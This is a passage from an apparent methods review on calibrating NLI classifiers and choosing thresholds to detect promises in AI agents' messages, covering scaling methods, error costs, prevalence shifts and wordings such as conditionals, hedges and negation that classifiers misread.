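Ranking should be checked separately from calibration, because one can improve or worsen without the other. In *CALIBER* (2026), some rival methods were slightly better at picking out a language model's wrong answers but had higher calibration error. Ranking is commonly measured by the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen commitment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-commitment. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) used the AUROC to test how well a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones when it picked out names in financial texts. The AUROC was 0.92 on texts like the training data but fell to 0.63 and 0.62 on two new kinds of text. The task is not NLI, but the model was an encoder, the same broad type as BERT and DeBERTa. A researcher who expects calibration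 to worsen on agents' messages should therefore not assume that ranking will stay as good.

### Temperature scaling and its limits

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number, T, before the softmax:

P(entailment) = exp(z_E / T) / [exp(z_E / T) + exp(z_N / T) + exp(z_C / T)]

A T above 1 pulls the three probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 pushes them apart. The researcher tries several values of T on labelled examples and keeps the one with the lowest log loss, which is the average of −log(probability given to the correct label).

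In the earlier example, raw scores of 3, 1 and −1 gave an entailment score of 0.87. With T = 1.2 the score is 0.82, and with T = 4.96 it is 0.47. Entailment ranks highest in every case because dividing the raw scores by a positive number doesn't change their order. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) describes this preservation of order as a defining property of the method. But a researcher with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would count the message as a promise before scaling and not after scaling with T = 4.96. Anyone who changes the temperature therefore has to choose the threshold again.

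A researcher who saved only probabilities can apply the same scaling by raising each one to the power 1/T and dividing each result by the sum of the results. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) gives this method but recommends saving raw scores, because rounding loses information in probabilities close to 0 or 1.

Temperature scaling has a more serious limitation when the researcher reduces the output to a single score s for "commitment or not". The scaled score is σ(logit(s) / T), where logit(s) = log(s / (1 − s)) and σ is its inverse. No value of T can move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. If only 40% of the messages that score 0.80 are commitments, the scaled score should be 0.40, but even a very large T only lowers it toward 0.50.

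Platt scaling corrects a score by rescaling its logit and adding a constant. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the corrected score as σ(a × logit(s) + b), where s is the original score and a and b are fitted to labelled data. With a = 1 and b = −1.8, a score of 0.80 becomes 0.40. Isotonic scaling is more flexible because it fits a step function that never decreases instead of a smooth curve, but it can easily overfit a small labelled set.

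*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) fitted each method on 1,000 labelled texts and found that the constant in Platt scaling made a large difference. When DeepSeek-V3.2 rated how emotionally aroused a text was, its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.534. Temperature scaling lowered this to 0.313 and Platt scaling to 0.028. The Brier score after temperature scaling was 0.251, almost exactly what a score of 0.5 for every text would give, so temperature scaling had probably moved nearly all the scores close to 0.5. These were a language model's own statements of confidence, and NLI scores may be less extreme, but scores for promises need the same kind of correction. If many messages entail an action without committing anybody to it, entailment scores are too high overall, and only a method with a constant can lower them enough.

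Neither method can correct a bad ranking. In all 22 combinations of model and task in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral*, the fitted a was positive, so Platt scaling left the order of the scores unchanged. If "I promise to cooperate" and "Going by my record, I'll be back to cooperating" both score 0.93, Platt scaling will give them the same new score.

### How well calibration carries over to new texts

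Early results on NLI calibration were encouraging. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) trained BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI's photo captions and tested them on unseen SNLI pairs and on MultiNLI. From SNLI to MultiNLI, BERT's accuracy fell from 90% to 74% and its ECE rose from 2.5% to 7.0%. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 91% to 79% and its ECE rose from 1.9% to 3.6%. The temperatures fitted on SNLI, 1.20 for BERT and 1.16 for RoBERTa, roughly halved ECE on MultiNLI as well, although the best temperatures for MultiNLI were slightly higher.

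That was a mild change of domain, since crowdworkers wrote both datasets under much the same instructions. Reusing the temperature failed on a harder change. BERT needed almost no scaling on a set of questions about how a described situation continues (T = 0.99), but it needed a T of 3.61 on a newer set designed to exploit the weaknesses of such models. Reusing the first temperature on the newer set left the calibration error at almost 13%. A follow-up, *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration* (2021), found that larger models tend to be better calibrated on unfamiliar data.

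More recent figures vary widely. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports an ECE of 0.114 for a BART-based model that checked facts against evidence, and temperature scaling reduced it considerably. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested seven "decision models", which return probabilities for options that the user supplies instead of generating text. Their ECE ranged from 0.02 to 0.07 on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with added explanations. Among prompted general-purpose models, the 8-billion-parameter Gemma 4 had both the highest ECE, 0.29 when it answered with one token, and the lowest, 0.04 when it gave a rationale in a structured format. How a researcher extracts the probability can therefore matter as much as the choice of model. All these figures are weak evidence about promises, because the e-SNLI results concern photo captions and the BART result concerns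 factual claims.

Dialogue is closer to what agents write. *BiCon-Gate* (Park and Zubiaga, 2026) checked factual claims made in conversations. It first rewrote a claim to stand alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name, and an NLI model helped decide whether the rewrite was faithful to the conversation. The best temperature on the paper's labelled conversations was 4.96, which is about four times the values for SNLI and is the temperature that turned 0.87 into 0.47 above. The conversational style may not be the whole cause, because the model differed from Desai and Durrett's, but anyone who took the raw scores as probabilities would have been badly overconfident.

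A threshold, like the scores, can fail in a new setting. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) used a small classifier to judge from a video model's internal activations whether the model had seen enough to answer a question. On a new benchmark, accuracy was 0.14 with the old threshold, which is worse than random guessing, and 0.87 with one chosen on the new data. The two figures add up to about 1, as they would if the old threshold put nearly every case on one side and the new one put nearly every case on the other, so the 0.87 doesn't prove that the classifier ranked the new cases well.

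No published figure can replace a labelled sample of agents' messages from the experiment. Even a few hundred labelled messages would show whether the scores are too high, and by how much.

### Deriving a threshold from the costs of errors

Once the scores are calibrated, the right threshold follows from how bad each kind of error is. Let p be the probability that a message is a commitment, C_FP the penalty for a false alarm (treating a non-commitment as a commitment), and C_FN the penalty for a miss (overlooking a commitment). Correct decisions have no penalty.

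If the researcher flags the message, it turns out not to be a commitment with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the researcher doesn't flag it, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the better choice when

(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, it is 0.8. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it is 0.1.

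How heavily to weigh false alarms against misses depends on what the study is for. A researcher who will publish the number of promises that a named model broke has reason to weigh false alarms heavily, since each one can add a promise the model never made to that count. Someone who uses the scores only to select messages for a person to read should worry more about misses, because the reader will catch the false alarms.

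The formula gives a bad threshold if the scores aren't calibrated. If the threshold is 0.8, as before, but only 40% of the messages scored 0.8 are commitments, then flagging one of them has an expected loss of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. That is six times the expected loss of leaving it out, which is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

### Correcting for how common commitments are

A score that is calibrated on one set of messages can be wrong on another simply because commitments are rarer there. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) gives the example of a bank that uses a model to sort customer messages and passes a message to a human when the model is less than 90% confident. The bank chose that threshold when one message in ten was a complaint. After an outage, four in ten are complaints. The model and the wording of complaints haven't changed, but 90% confidence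 no longer corresponds to the same chance of being right.

The correction follows from Bayes' rule and is easiest to see in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.90, for example, corresponds to odds of 9. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after reading a message equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the message.

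A score calibrated on NLI training data will be too high if commitments are rarer among an agent's messages than entailments are in that data. The training data contain roughly equal numbers of the three labels, so about a third of the pairs are entailments, and the prior odds of entailment are (1/3) / (2/3) = 0.5. A calibrated score of 0.90 means posterior odds of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so the evidence must have multiplied the prior odds by 18. If only 10% of an agent's messages are commitments, the prior odds are 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9. Evidence of the same strength raises them to 18 × 1/9 = 2, which is a probability of about 0.67 instead of 0.90.

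In general, if π is the old prevalence, π′ the new one and p the old calibrated score, the corrected score is

p′ = p(π′/π) / [p(π′/π) + (1 − p)(1 − π′)/(1 − π)].

The table applies this to four scores that are calibrated where a third of the pairs are entailments.

| Original score | If 50% are commitments | If 10% are | If 2% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
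| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

A researcher can also keep the original scores and change the threshold. If 10% of messages are commitments, a threshold of about 0.95 on the original score is equivalent to a threshold of 0.8 on the corrected probability.

The correction is valid only if the messages in each class, those that make a commitment and those that don't, look the same in both settings. Moving from NLI training data to agents' messages violates this condition. Crowdworkers wrote neutral sentences about the same scene as the premise, while much of what agents write has nothing to do with the action in the hypothesis. Promises between players also don't look like captions. The worked example shows the size of the effect, but it is not a method for using MultiNLI scores on agents' messages.

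The condition is more plausible between two experiments with the same game and agents, where only the frequency of promising has changed. It can still fail, for example if the second experiment's instructions encourage caution. Agents may then write "I'll try to cooperate" where they used to write "I will", which changes the commitments themselves.

Often nobody knows the new prevalence. Iqbal and colleagues tested a method that Saerens and colleagues proposed in 2002 for estimating it without labels. The researcher guesses a prevalence, corrects every score for it, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. For Jev, a commercial decision model, this lowered ECE by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech, the two datasets where its calibration was initially worst. The method made no clear difference on three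 other datasets. Recalibrating with labelled examples lowered the error much more.

Iqbal and colleagues also concluded that changes in prevalence affected the decision models less than their existing calibration error did. They simulated each change by resampling the same labelled texts, so the condition that messages within each class stay the same held by design. A real change of experiment would probably degrade the scores more. Labels are therefore best used first to calibrate the scores for agents' messages, with the prevalence correction as a refinement.

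### Thresholds that researchers have used

Researchers have used thresholds from 0.03 to 0.99 with NLI models, and the best documented cases show why no single value has become standard.

Schuster and colleagues warned that their model's softmax scores were not calibrated and should not be treated as probabilities. For their collection of long documents, they tried thresholds in steps of 0.05 on 500 labelled examples and found that 0.95 worked best. On the test set, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 increased F1 from 0.345 to 0.408. Recall fell from 80% to 59%, while precision rose from 22% to about 31% (calculated from the F1 and recall), so about two-thirds of the flagged pairs were still wrong.

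The high threshold fits the argument about prevalence. The reported recall figures imply that 59 of the 500 tuning examples were entailed, or about 12%, compared with roughly a third in standard NLI training data. The small tuning set was also large enough, since F1 was 0.419 on those 500 examples and only slightly lower on the test set. Tuning also made up for most of the harm from a worse scoring formula. With the neutral label dropped and the threshold tuned, F1 was 0.397, close to the 0.408 for the three-label score.

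The strongest case against a default of 0.5 comes from Chausson and Ross (2024), in *Detecting Statements in Text*. They used a BART model trained on MultiNLI to find claims in texts from the web, such as "Greenland is gaining ice" or "I dislike myself", and chose a separate threshold for each claim. Their method works like a guessing game:

1. Treat every threshold between 0 and 1 as equally likely to be the best one.
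2. Take the middle of that distribution and find the text whose score is closest to it.
3. Ask a person whether the text contains the claim.
4. If it does, shift probability towards lower thresholds, and if it doesn't, towards higher ones. A setting of 0.7 for the reliability of each answer keeps one odd text from deciding the matter.
5. Repeat until the distribution is narrow or no suitable text is left.

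This took 12 to 21 labels per claim on average. The table compares the results with a fixed threshold of 0.5.

| Task | Claims | Range of tuned thresholds | F1, tuned | F1 at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change denial | 31 | 0.34 to 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| Topic and stance of tweets | 85 | 0.03 to 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Symptoms of depression | 64 | 0.52 to 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.07 |

The large differences on climate and depression exceed what we should expect in a study of promises. In those two tasks, a text counted as belonging to a category if any one of the category's claims passed its threshold, so false alarms on separate claims added up. Using one hypothesis per action gives each message fewer chances to trigger a false alarm.

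The individual thresholds were also uncertain. When Chausson and Ross repeated the procedure on three separate parts of the climate data, the highest and lowest thresholds for the same claim differed by 0.13 on average and by up to 0.28. The difference was at most 0.12 for claims where the procedure had narrowed the range properly in all three parts. In a separate test, the estimates settled after about 30 labels, around 0.03 from the best value. Twenty labels are enough to rule out a bad default but not to choose between 0.80 and 0.85.

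For promises, the most useful finding is how much the best threshold varied between claims with the same model. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) likewise cautions that a raw score of 0.9 for one candidate answer may not mean the same as 0.9 for another. A researcher should therefore check that "I will choose Option A" and "I will choose Option B" are scored comparably before applying one threshold to both, even though they look interchangeable. If the Option B hypothesis scores slightly too high, the agents will seem to promise cooperation more often than they do.

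The best threshold also depends on what the score is used for. Park and Zubiaga scored each rewritten claim with a weighted mix of entailment, absence of contradiction and similarity of wording, and tried thresholds from 0.20 to 1.00. For finding relevant documents, results were about equally good from 0.4 to 0.6, and they chose 0.50. For deciding whether a claim was true, results peaked near 0.70. At that threshold, F1 on the test set was 62.9%, compared with 61.9% when the system accepted every rewrite and 61.1% when it used none. The gains are small, and Park and Zubiaga note that other kinds of data may need new thresholds.

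In their study of medical answers, Wang and Yang counted two reasoning steps as contradictory if the NLI model gave them a contradiction probability above 0.7, however similar the wording. They give no reason for this threshold in the appendix that sets it. After the agents debated, contradictions fell from 10.4% to 3.5% of matched steps on one set of about 500 questions and from 14.4% to 5.4% on the other. The similarity of the agents' reasoning also fell, from 0.80 on both sets to 0.79 and 0.77. Wang and Yang call this drop in contradictions without a rise in similarity the "consistency illusion".

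The fall in contradictions is less certain than the fall in similarity. The calculation excludes the questions on which the agents reached no majority after the debate, about 15% of the total. Counting them all as fully contradictory would raise the rates after debate to 18% and 19%, higher than before. Replacing the NLI model with another left the main comparison almost unchanged on 100 questions, which is reassuring about the choice of model but doesn't test the 0.7 threshold.

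When Wang and Yang made the agents state each claim and its medical basis in a fixed format, the contradiction rate after debate was 9.8% on the first set of questions, compared with 3.5% in free text. They attribute the higher rate to the format, which exposes contradictions that vague writing would hide. But an NLI model may also give more extreme scores to short, explicit statements, and a single threshold can't separate these explanations. Studies of promises are likely to have the same problem. If one language model writes curt messages and another writes rambling ones, using the same threshold for both may inflate the first model's count of promises relative to the second's, even if both promise equally often.

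Papers also use "calibration" to mean different things. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026) describes a system that checks whether citations support claims. The system multiplies the probabilities of its four labels by 1.40, 0.90, 0.65 and 1.00, then chooses the label with the largest result. The multipliers are meant to raise F1. The results are not probabilities that a message belongs to a class, so they would be the wrong input for the cost formula.

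### A procedure for agents' messages

No published study has tested a full procedure for choosing a commitment threshold. The steps below combine the methods that worked on related tasks.

1. **Draw a random sample of messages and label them.** People mark each message as a commitment to the named action or not, following written rules, and they also need a way to record disagreement. The sample should cover every agent and every action. If promises are so rare that a random sample contains very few, the researcher can add high-scoring messages, but then has to weight the results to undo the extra sampling.

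2. **Split the sample into a tuning set and a test set.** All messages from one game belong in the same set. Agents often repeat themselves, and a test message that is nearly a copy of a tuning message makes the threshold look better than it is.

3. **Check the ranking and the calibration on the tuning set.** This means computing the AUROC and printing a table of scores against actual frequencies, for each agent and each hypothesis if there are enough labels. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, the researcher should go back to the hypothesis or the model. If the scores rank well but run too high, Platt scaling is the first thing to try.

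4. **Decide on the costs, then sweep the thresholds.** Fixing the costs first prevents the researcher from choosing whichever threshold gives the most striking result. Steps of 0.05 are fine up to 0.90, but above that they should be 0.01 or smaller, because many of the thresholds that Chausson and Ross found were between 0.94 and 0.99. If a wide range of thresholds performs about equally well, a value near its middle is safer than a narrow peak.

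5. **Set aside an "unclear" band for people to read.** The cost argument extends to this case. If reading a message costs C_R and the reader is always right, it is worth reading whenever p is between C_R / C_FN and 1 − C_R / C_FP. With a false alarm costing 4, a miss 1 and a reading 0.4, that is from 0.4 to 0.9. The researcher counts messages above 0.9 as commitments, ignores those below 0.4 and reads the rest. If reading costs more than 0.8 in this example, the band disappears and the single threshold of 0.8 is best.

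6. **Apply the chosen settings once to the test set.** The report should give precision and recall with their uncertainty, which is often larger than people expect. If 10% of 500 test messages are commitments, recall depends on only 50 messages, and a recall of 80% has a margin of about 11 percentage points either way.

7. **Repeat the study's main result at several thresholds.** For example, the researcher could report the number of promises and the share broken at 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and the chosen value. If one model breaks more promises than another at every threshold, the choice of threshold doesn't explain the difference. If their order changes between 0.7 and 0.9, the study has not established which model is less reliable.

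8. **Label a fresh sample when the setting changes.** A new game, a new set of instructions or a new model can all alter how agents word their promises. Fifty or a hundred new labels won't support a precise new threshold, but they will usually reveal whether the old one has failed badly.

The guessing procedure that Chausson and Ross used can reduce the number of labels needed in step 4, especially when there are many hypotheses. It can't replace the random samples, because it collects labels near the threshold, where messages are hardest to classify. Precision or recall computed from those labels would not describe the messages as a whole.

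## Wordings the classifier misreads

A message can contain every word of the hypothesis without committing its sender. "If you choose Option B, I will choose Option B" and "I never said I will choose Option B" both include the words "I will choose Option B", but the first is a conditional offer and the second is closer to a denial. NLI classifiers tend to score such messages too high because, in their training data, a hypothesis made up of the premise's words usually followed from the premise.

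No published study seems to have tested NLI classifiers on these wordings in messages that commit an agent to act. Any errors predicted here for agents' messages are inferences from tests on other sentences, many of them about lawyers, doctors and actors.

### Three shortcuts

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested whether models trained on MultiNLI rely on three rules of thumb. For each rule, the table gives one of their examples and an invented message that would trigger the same error.

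| Shortcut | Rule | Example of the error | The same error with an agent's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | A premise entails anything built from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor" | "Will you help if I ask?" entails "I will help you" |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced" | "Everyone but I will choose Option B" entails "I will choose Option B" |
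| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, such as a clause | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept" | "If you support me, I will support you" entails "I will support you" |

A model can pick up these rules because they usually work in its training data. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 MultiNLI training pairs that fit the word-overlap rule and 261 that break it. For the constituent rule, the counts were 1,004 and 58. About half of the 261 exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model can handle those by learning that "not" signals contradiction, and still apply the overlap rule to everything else.

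The HANS test set contains 30,000 pairs generated from 30 sentence templates. In every pair, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. Half the pairs are entailments, where word-overlap shortcuts give the right answer, and half are not. The vocabulary is simple, and any of the people could plausibly do any of the actions, so a model can't succeed by guessing which event is more likely.

BERT had 84% accuracy on MultiNLI's own test set. On HANS, when the correct answer was entailment, it was right on 95% of the word overlap cases, 99% of the subsequence cases and 98% of the constituent cases. When the correct answer was not entailment, its accuracy on the same three types was 16%, 4% and 16%, where guessing would give 50%. Three older kinds of model did about as badly or worse. People also find HANS harder than ordinary NLI, but their errors are not as one-sided. Crowdworkers were right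 on 75% of the entailments and 77% of the rest, and three linguists averaged 97% overall.

### How newer models do

Those figures describe models from 2018 and earlier, and the cause was mostly the training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MultiNLI, BERT scored about 100% on every part of HANS. But it did not always learn the general principle. In another experiment, they left some templates out of the added data and tested BERT on those. It was right on 98% of sentences like "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker", which do not establish that the lawyer saw the banker. It was right on only 43% of sentences like "The president remembered that the actors performed", which do establish that the actors performed. BERT had apparently become less likely to label "that" clauses in general as entailed.

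More recent classifiers do better without special training. *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (Popovič and Färber, 2025) reports 79.1% on HANS for a DeBERTa-large model trained on Adversarial NLI, a dataset that people wrote to defeat earlier models. BERT averages about 55%. Since half of HANS consists of entailments, the DeBERTa model must have been right on at least 58% of the pairs where the shortcuts fail, but it could still raise many false alarms.

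Good results on standard tests don't guarantee good results on HANS. Popovič and Färber also built two classifiers that explain their decisions by pointing to parts of the premise. Their accuracy on Adversarial NLI was almost identical, at 65.6% and 65.8%, but one scored 77% on HANS and the other 33%. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) also found large differences on HANS between models with similar test scores. This is one more reason to test the exact version of the classifier that will score the messages.

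General-purpose language models vary too. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had not been trained to follow instructions. The models did poorly on HANS with no worked examples in the prompt and much better with even one. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, scored 52.3%, barely above guessing. None of these results shows how the strongest current models would do.

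Newer classifiers can also err in the opposite direction. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) used 188 pairs to test whether models detect that roundabout wording, such as "Larry caused the car to stop" instead of "Larry stopped the car", suggests something unusual. DeBERTa-v3-large labeled every pair neutral, and BART-large labeled 98% of them neutral. Neutral is defensible on a strict reading, since neither wording specifies how Larry stopped the car. But a classifier that misses such hints could also miss some real commitments and give high scores to messages that merely repeat the right words.

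### Conditions

"If you support me, I will support you" is a conditional promise. The agent owes its support only once the partner has given theirs, so the right label for the hypothesis "I will support you" is neutral, but the classifier is likely to give it a high score. If the partner then withholds support and the agent does the same, a study that relies on the score will wrongly record a broken promise.

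HANS tests both clauses of conditional sentences. BERT was right half the time about the clause that follows "if" or "unless", so it had partly learned that "if you support me" doesn't mean the partner will. On the main clause, which contains the pledge in a conditional promise, its accuracy was 0%. When McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on HANS-like data without the main-clause template, its accuracy on that template rose only to 17%. The HANS sentences are in the past tense and contain no promises, but they have the same grammatical structure as conditional promises.

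Threats can express a condition with "or" instead of "if". An agent that writes "Choose Option B, or I will choose Option A" is saying what it will do if the partner refuses, but a classifier may label the message as an unconditional pledge to choose Option A. BERT correctly classified 1% of the HANS sentences that join two clauses with "or".

A partial remedy is to score a second hypothesis that includes the condition, such as "If you support me, I will support you." A high score for this one and a low score for "I will support you" suggests a conditional promise. If both scores are high, the classifier may have ignored the condition, or the pledge may be unconditional, since an unconditional pledge entails the conditional one. Searching the messages for "if", "unless", "once", "as long as" and "provided" finds most of the doubtful cases. A person still has to read them, because a message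 like "If you're wondering, I'll choose Option B" contains "if" but is an unconditional pledge.

### Verbs that embed the action

Agents often put the action after another verb, and that verb determines whether they have committed themselves.

| Message | Right reading | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| "I promise to choose Option B" | A commitment | None |
| "We agreed to choose Option B" | A report of an earlier commitment, which may still bind | The score doesn't show whether the agreement still holds |
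| "I plan to choose Option B" | A plan that the agent may change | Scores like a promise |
| "I'll try to choose Option B" | A commitment to make an effort | Scores like a promise of the result |
| "I refuse to choose Option B" | A refusal | Probably none |
| "I won't refuse to choose Option B" | Willingness, perhaps a reluctant yes | Hard to predict |

The closest evidence is *How well do NLI models capture verb veridicality?* by Ross and Pavlick (2019). A verb is veridical if it implies that the embedded event happened. "He managed to leave" implies that he left, while "He hoped to leave" doesn't tell the reader whether he did. The researchers took 1,498 sentences with 137 such verbs from MultiNLI, made a negated copy of each, and used the embedded clause as the hypothesis. Three people rated each pair from −2 (definitely not true) to 2 (definitely true). The researchers then compared these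 ratings with the output of a BERT model trained on MultiNLI without those pairs.

For 93 of the verbs, linguistic theory predicts that the sentence leaves open whether the action happens. These include "plan to", "try to", "intend to", "hope to", "agree to" and "promise to". In affirmative sentences with these verbs, BERT's label matched the human judgement only 21% of the time. It tended to predict entailment, and its confidence in affirmative sentences was nearly always above 99%. Human raters also tended towards entailment, but less strongly. They gave an average rating of 1.3 to the claim that most visitors linger in Formentera after being told that most visitors prefer to linger there.

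Ross and Pavlick asked whether an event took place. Their test treats "promised to" and "planned to" alike, because people break promises and abandon plans. A study of commitments has to separate promises from plans. A classifier that gives nearly every such verb a score of 0.99 will count plans, hopes and attempts along with the promises.

Affirmative refusals are safer to score. For sentences with "refuse to", "decline to" and one similar verb, BERT's labels matched people's judgments on 93% of the affirmative versions but only 2% of the negated ones. A message like "I won't refuse to cooperate" therefore needs human review.

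More suitable training data helps a model interpret verbs but not the sentences around them. In *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2021) trained BERT on seven datasets to predict how factual an event is, from −3 to 3. Its predictions correlated with human ratings at 0.87 on the sentences from Ross and Pavlick's study, but it relied heavily on the verb. Among sentences with the same verb and grammatical pattern, the human ratings had an average variance of 0.64 and the predictions only 0.19.

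Context and tense caused some of the clearest failures. "She had meant to warn Mr. Brown" implies that she didn't warn him, and people rated the warning at −2.5, but the model predicted −0.24. In another example, a character who was convinced that some people would turn up at a house in Soho adds, "but it appears I was mistaken". People rated their arrival at −2, but the model predicted 0.98. An agent that writes "I was sure I'd choose Option B, but I've changed my mind" could cause the same error.

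Jiang and de Marneffe also examined the model's worst errors. In a dataset of passages with several sentences of context, 34 of the 55 errors involved context that showed whether the event was real. All these results concern commitment to a claim being true, and all come from BERT. A newer classifier may separate the verbs better, but a researcher should check that before relying on it.

### Negation and its scope

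A plain refusal such as "I will not choose Option B" should be easy, because "not" is a familiar sign of contradiction in NLI training data. The harder cases are those where "not" applies to something other than the action:

- **"I can't promise I'll choose Option B."** The negation covers the promise. The agent has neither committed itself nor ruled the action out, so the right label is neutral. The classifier may find a pledge in the last five words, or a contradiction because of "can't".
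- **"Not only will I choose Option B, I'll do it every round."** The agent has committed itself. A classifier that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction will miss it.
- **"I won't choose Option A."** In a game with two options, this commits the agent to Option B. A classifier that doesn't know there are only two options should answer neutral.
- **"I don't think I'll choose Option B."** In ordinary English this means "I think I won't."

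BERT handled sentences with "I don't think" fairly well in Jiang and de Marneffe's study, but it also applied the pattern where it didn't fit. One speaker asked, "are you saying you don't think anything should be done in the short term?" People rated the embedded claim 0 (neutral), since the speaker was only asking, but the model predicted −1.73. A classifier might similarly misread an agent's question about its partner's position ("So you don't think I'll choose Option B?") as a refusal to choose Option B.

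Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) used three NLI tests of negation in *Language models are not naysayers*. NegNLI has 4,500 pairs made by adding "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both. NaN-NLI has 258 pairs in which the negation covers only part of the sentence, as in "Not all people have had the opportunities you have had". MoNLI tests how negation reverses inferences about categories. Someone who owns a dog owns a mammal, but someone who doesn't own a dog may still own a mammal. Similarly, an agent that says it won't share its logs hasn't ruled out sharing other data.

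Most of the models that Truong and colleagues tested did worse than guessing on most of these tests, and larger models did hardly any better. Only the newest models trained to follow instructions beat chance. But these were all prompted text generators from 2023 or earlier, not trained NLI classifiers, and training can make a large difference. On the related task of telling synonyms from antonyms, the prompted models performed at chance, while an earlier study reached 92.5% by training BERT-large on the task.

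Larger size and extra training both seem to help BERT-type models handle negation. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) reports scores of 48.2 for RoBERTa-base and 64.9 for RoBERTa-large on a question-answering benchmark about negation. Further training on pairs of neighbouring sentences, with negations added or removed, raised RoBERTa-base to 57.3. These results modestly support choosing the larger version of an NLI model when messages contain many negations.

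### Hedges, modals and ability

"I'll probably choose Option B" is a prediction with some doubt. "I might choose Option B" leaves both options open, and in "I should be able to send the file by Friday" the agent says what it expects to be possible. None is a firm commitment, but each shares nearly all its words with the hypothesis, so the likely error is to score it about the same as a plain "I will".

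HANS has one relevant template, with sentences such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", and BERT was right on 8% of them. This error seems easier to correct than the problem with conditions, because after training on HANS-like data that contained no sentences of this type, BERT was right on 84% of those with adverbs like "probably" and 96% of those with adverbs like "certainly". The templates don't cover "might", "could" or "should be able to", so expecting errors on those words is an extrapolation.

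Statements of ability are harder for people to label as well. "I can send the file by Friday" only says what the agent is able to do, so the right label for the hypothesis "I will send the file by Friday" is neutral. But when the same sentence answers "Could you send it by Friday?", it normally means yes. Annotators need a rule for this before they start labeling, or they will disagree with each other as much as they disagree with the classifier.

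One alternative is to detect hedges separately and record them next to the entailment score. In *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives*, Paige, Soubki and colleagues (2024) marked the hedges in 63 spoken retellings of a Roadrunner cartoon. About a quarter of the lines contained one. A BERT model trained on these labels found hedges with an F1 of 0.91. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, reached 0.71 with three examples in the prompt and 0.54 with one. The results suggest that a small model can detect hedges well if it is trained on labeled text like the text it will be used on.

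A hedge detector trained on cartoon retellings shouldn't be used on agents' messages. Paige and colleagues counted "like", "just" and "you know" as hedges, which matter in speech but are weak evidence of whether an agent has committed to an action. They also point out that "I think" often marks doubt, but may not when someone has asked for the speaker's opinion. An agent may also write "I think I'll go with Option B, if that's all right" out of politeness when it has already decided.

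### Proposals

"Let's both choose Option B next round" proposes a joint plan. Both players may well be committed if the partner agrees, but the proposal alone commits neither of them. The classifier will probably still give "I will choose Option B" a high score, because "both" includes the speaker and a reader would reasonably expect someone who proposes Option B to choose it. Some of Claude's messages in the apology experiment made proposals like this.

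There is no direct test of proposals, so this error is also inferred. The best indication is that the classifiers in Gubelmann and colleagues' study did badly on premises that make no claim, and "Let's both choose Option B" is a premise of that kind. The classifier could make the same error on "Shall we both choose Option B?" and "We'd do best if we both chose Option B."

Proposals are common in games that reward coordination, and counting them as promises could change a study's main result. An agent that suggests cooperating, gets no answer and then defects is different from one that promises to cooperate and then defects. It is safest to label proposals as a separate category, record whether the partner accepted, and report the rate of broken promises with and without accepted proposals counted as promises.

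### The wrong speaker or the wrong actor

An agent that writes "You told Agent 3 that I will choose Option B" is reporting someone else's claim, which it may be about to dispute. BERT was right on 22% of HANS sentences like "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker". Jiang and de Marneffe report a similar pattern in a news dataset labelled by linguists, where 44% of the errors they found were reported events that BERT predicted to be factual but the linguists had marked as neutral. Ordinary readers often accept such reports too, so BERT may have learned this from its other, crowdsourced training data.

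Drafts that an AI assistant writes for a user can be scored as the assistant's own commitments. Suppose a user asks for help with an email and the assistant replies, "You could write: 'I will deliver the report by Friday.'" If the user sends it, only the user has made a promise. But if the researcher splits messages into sentences, the quoted sentence may become a premise identical to the hypothesis, and even a perfect classifier would have to call it an entailment. No study seems to have measured this error. Researchers can avoid it with a program that removes quotations, code and text marked as a draft before scoring.

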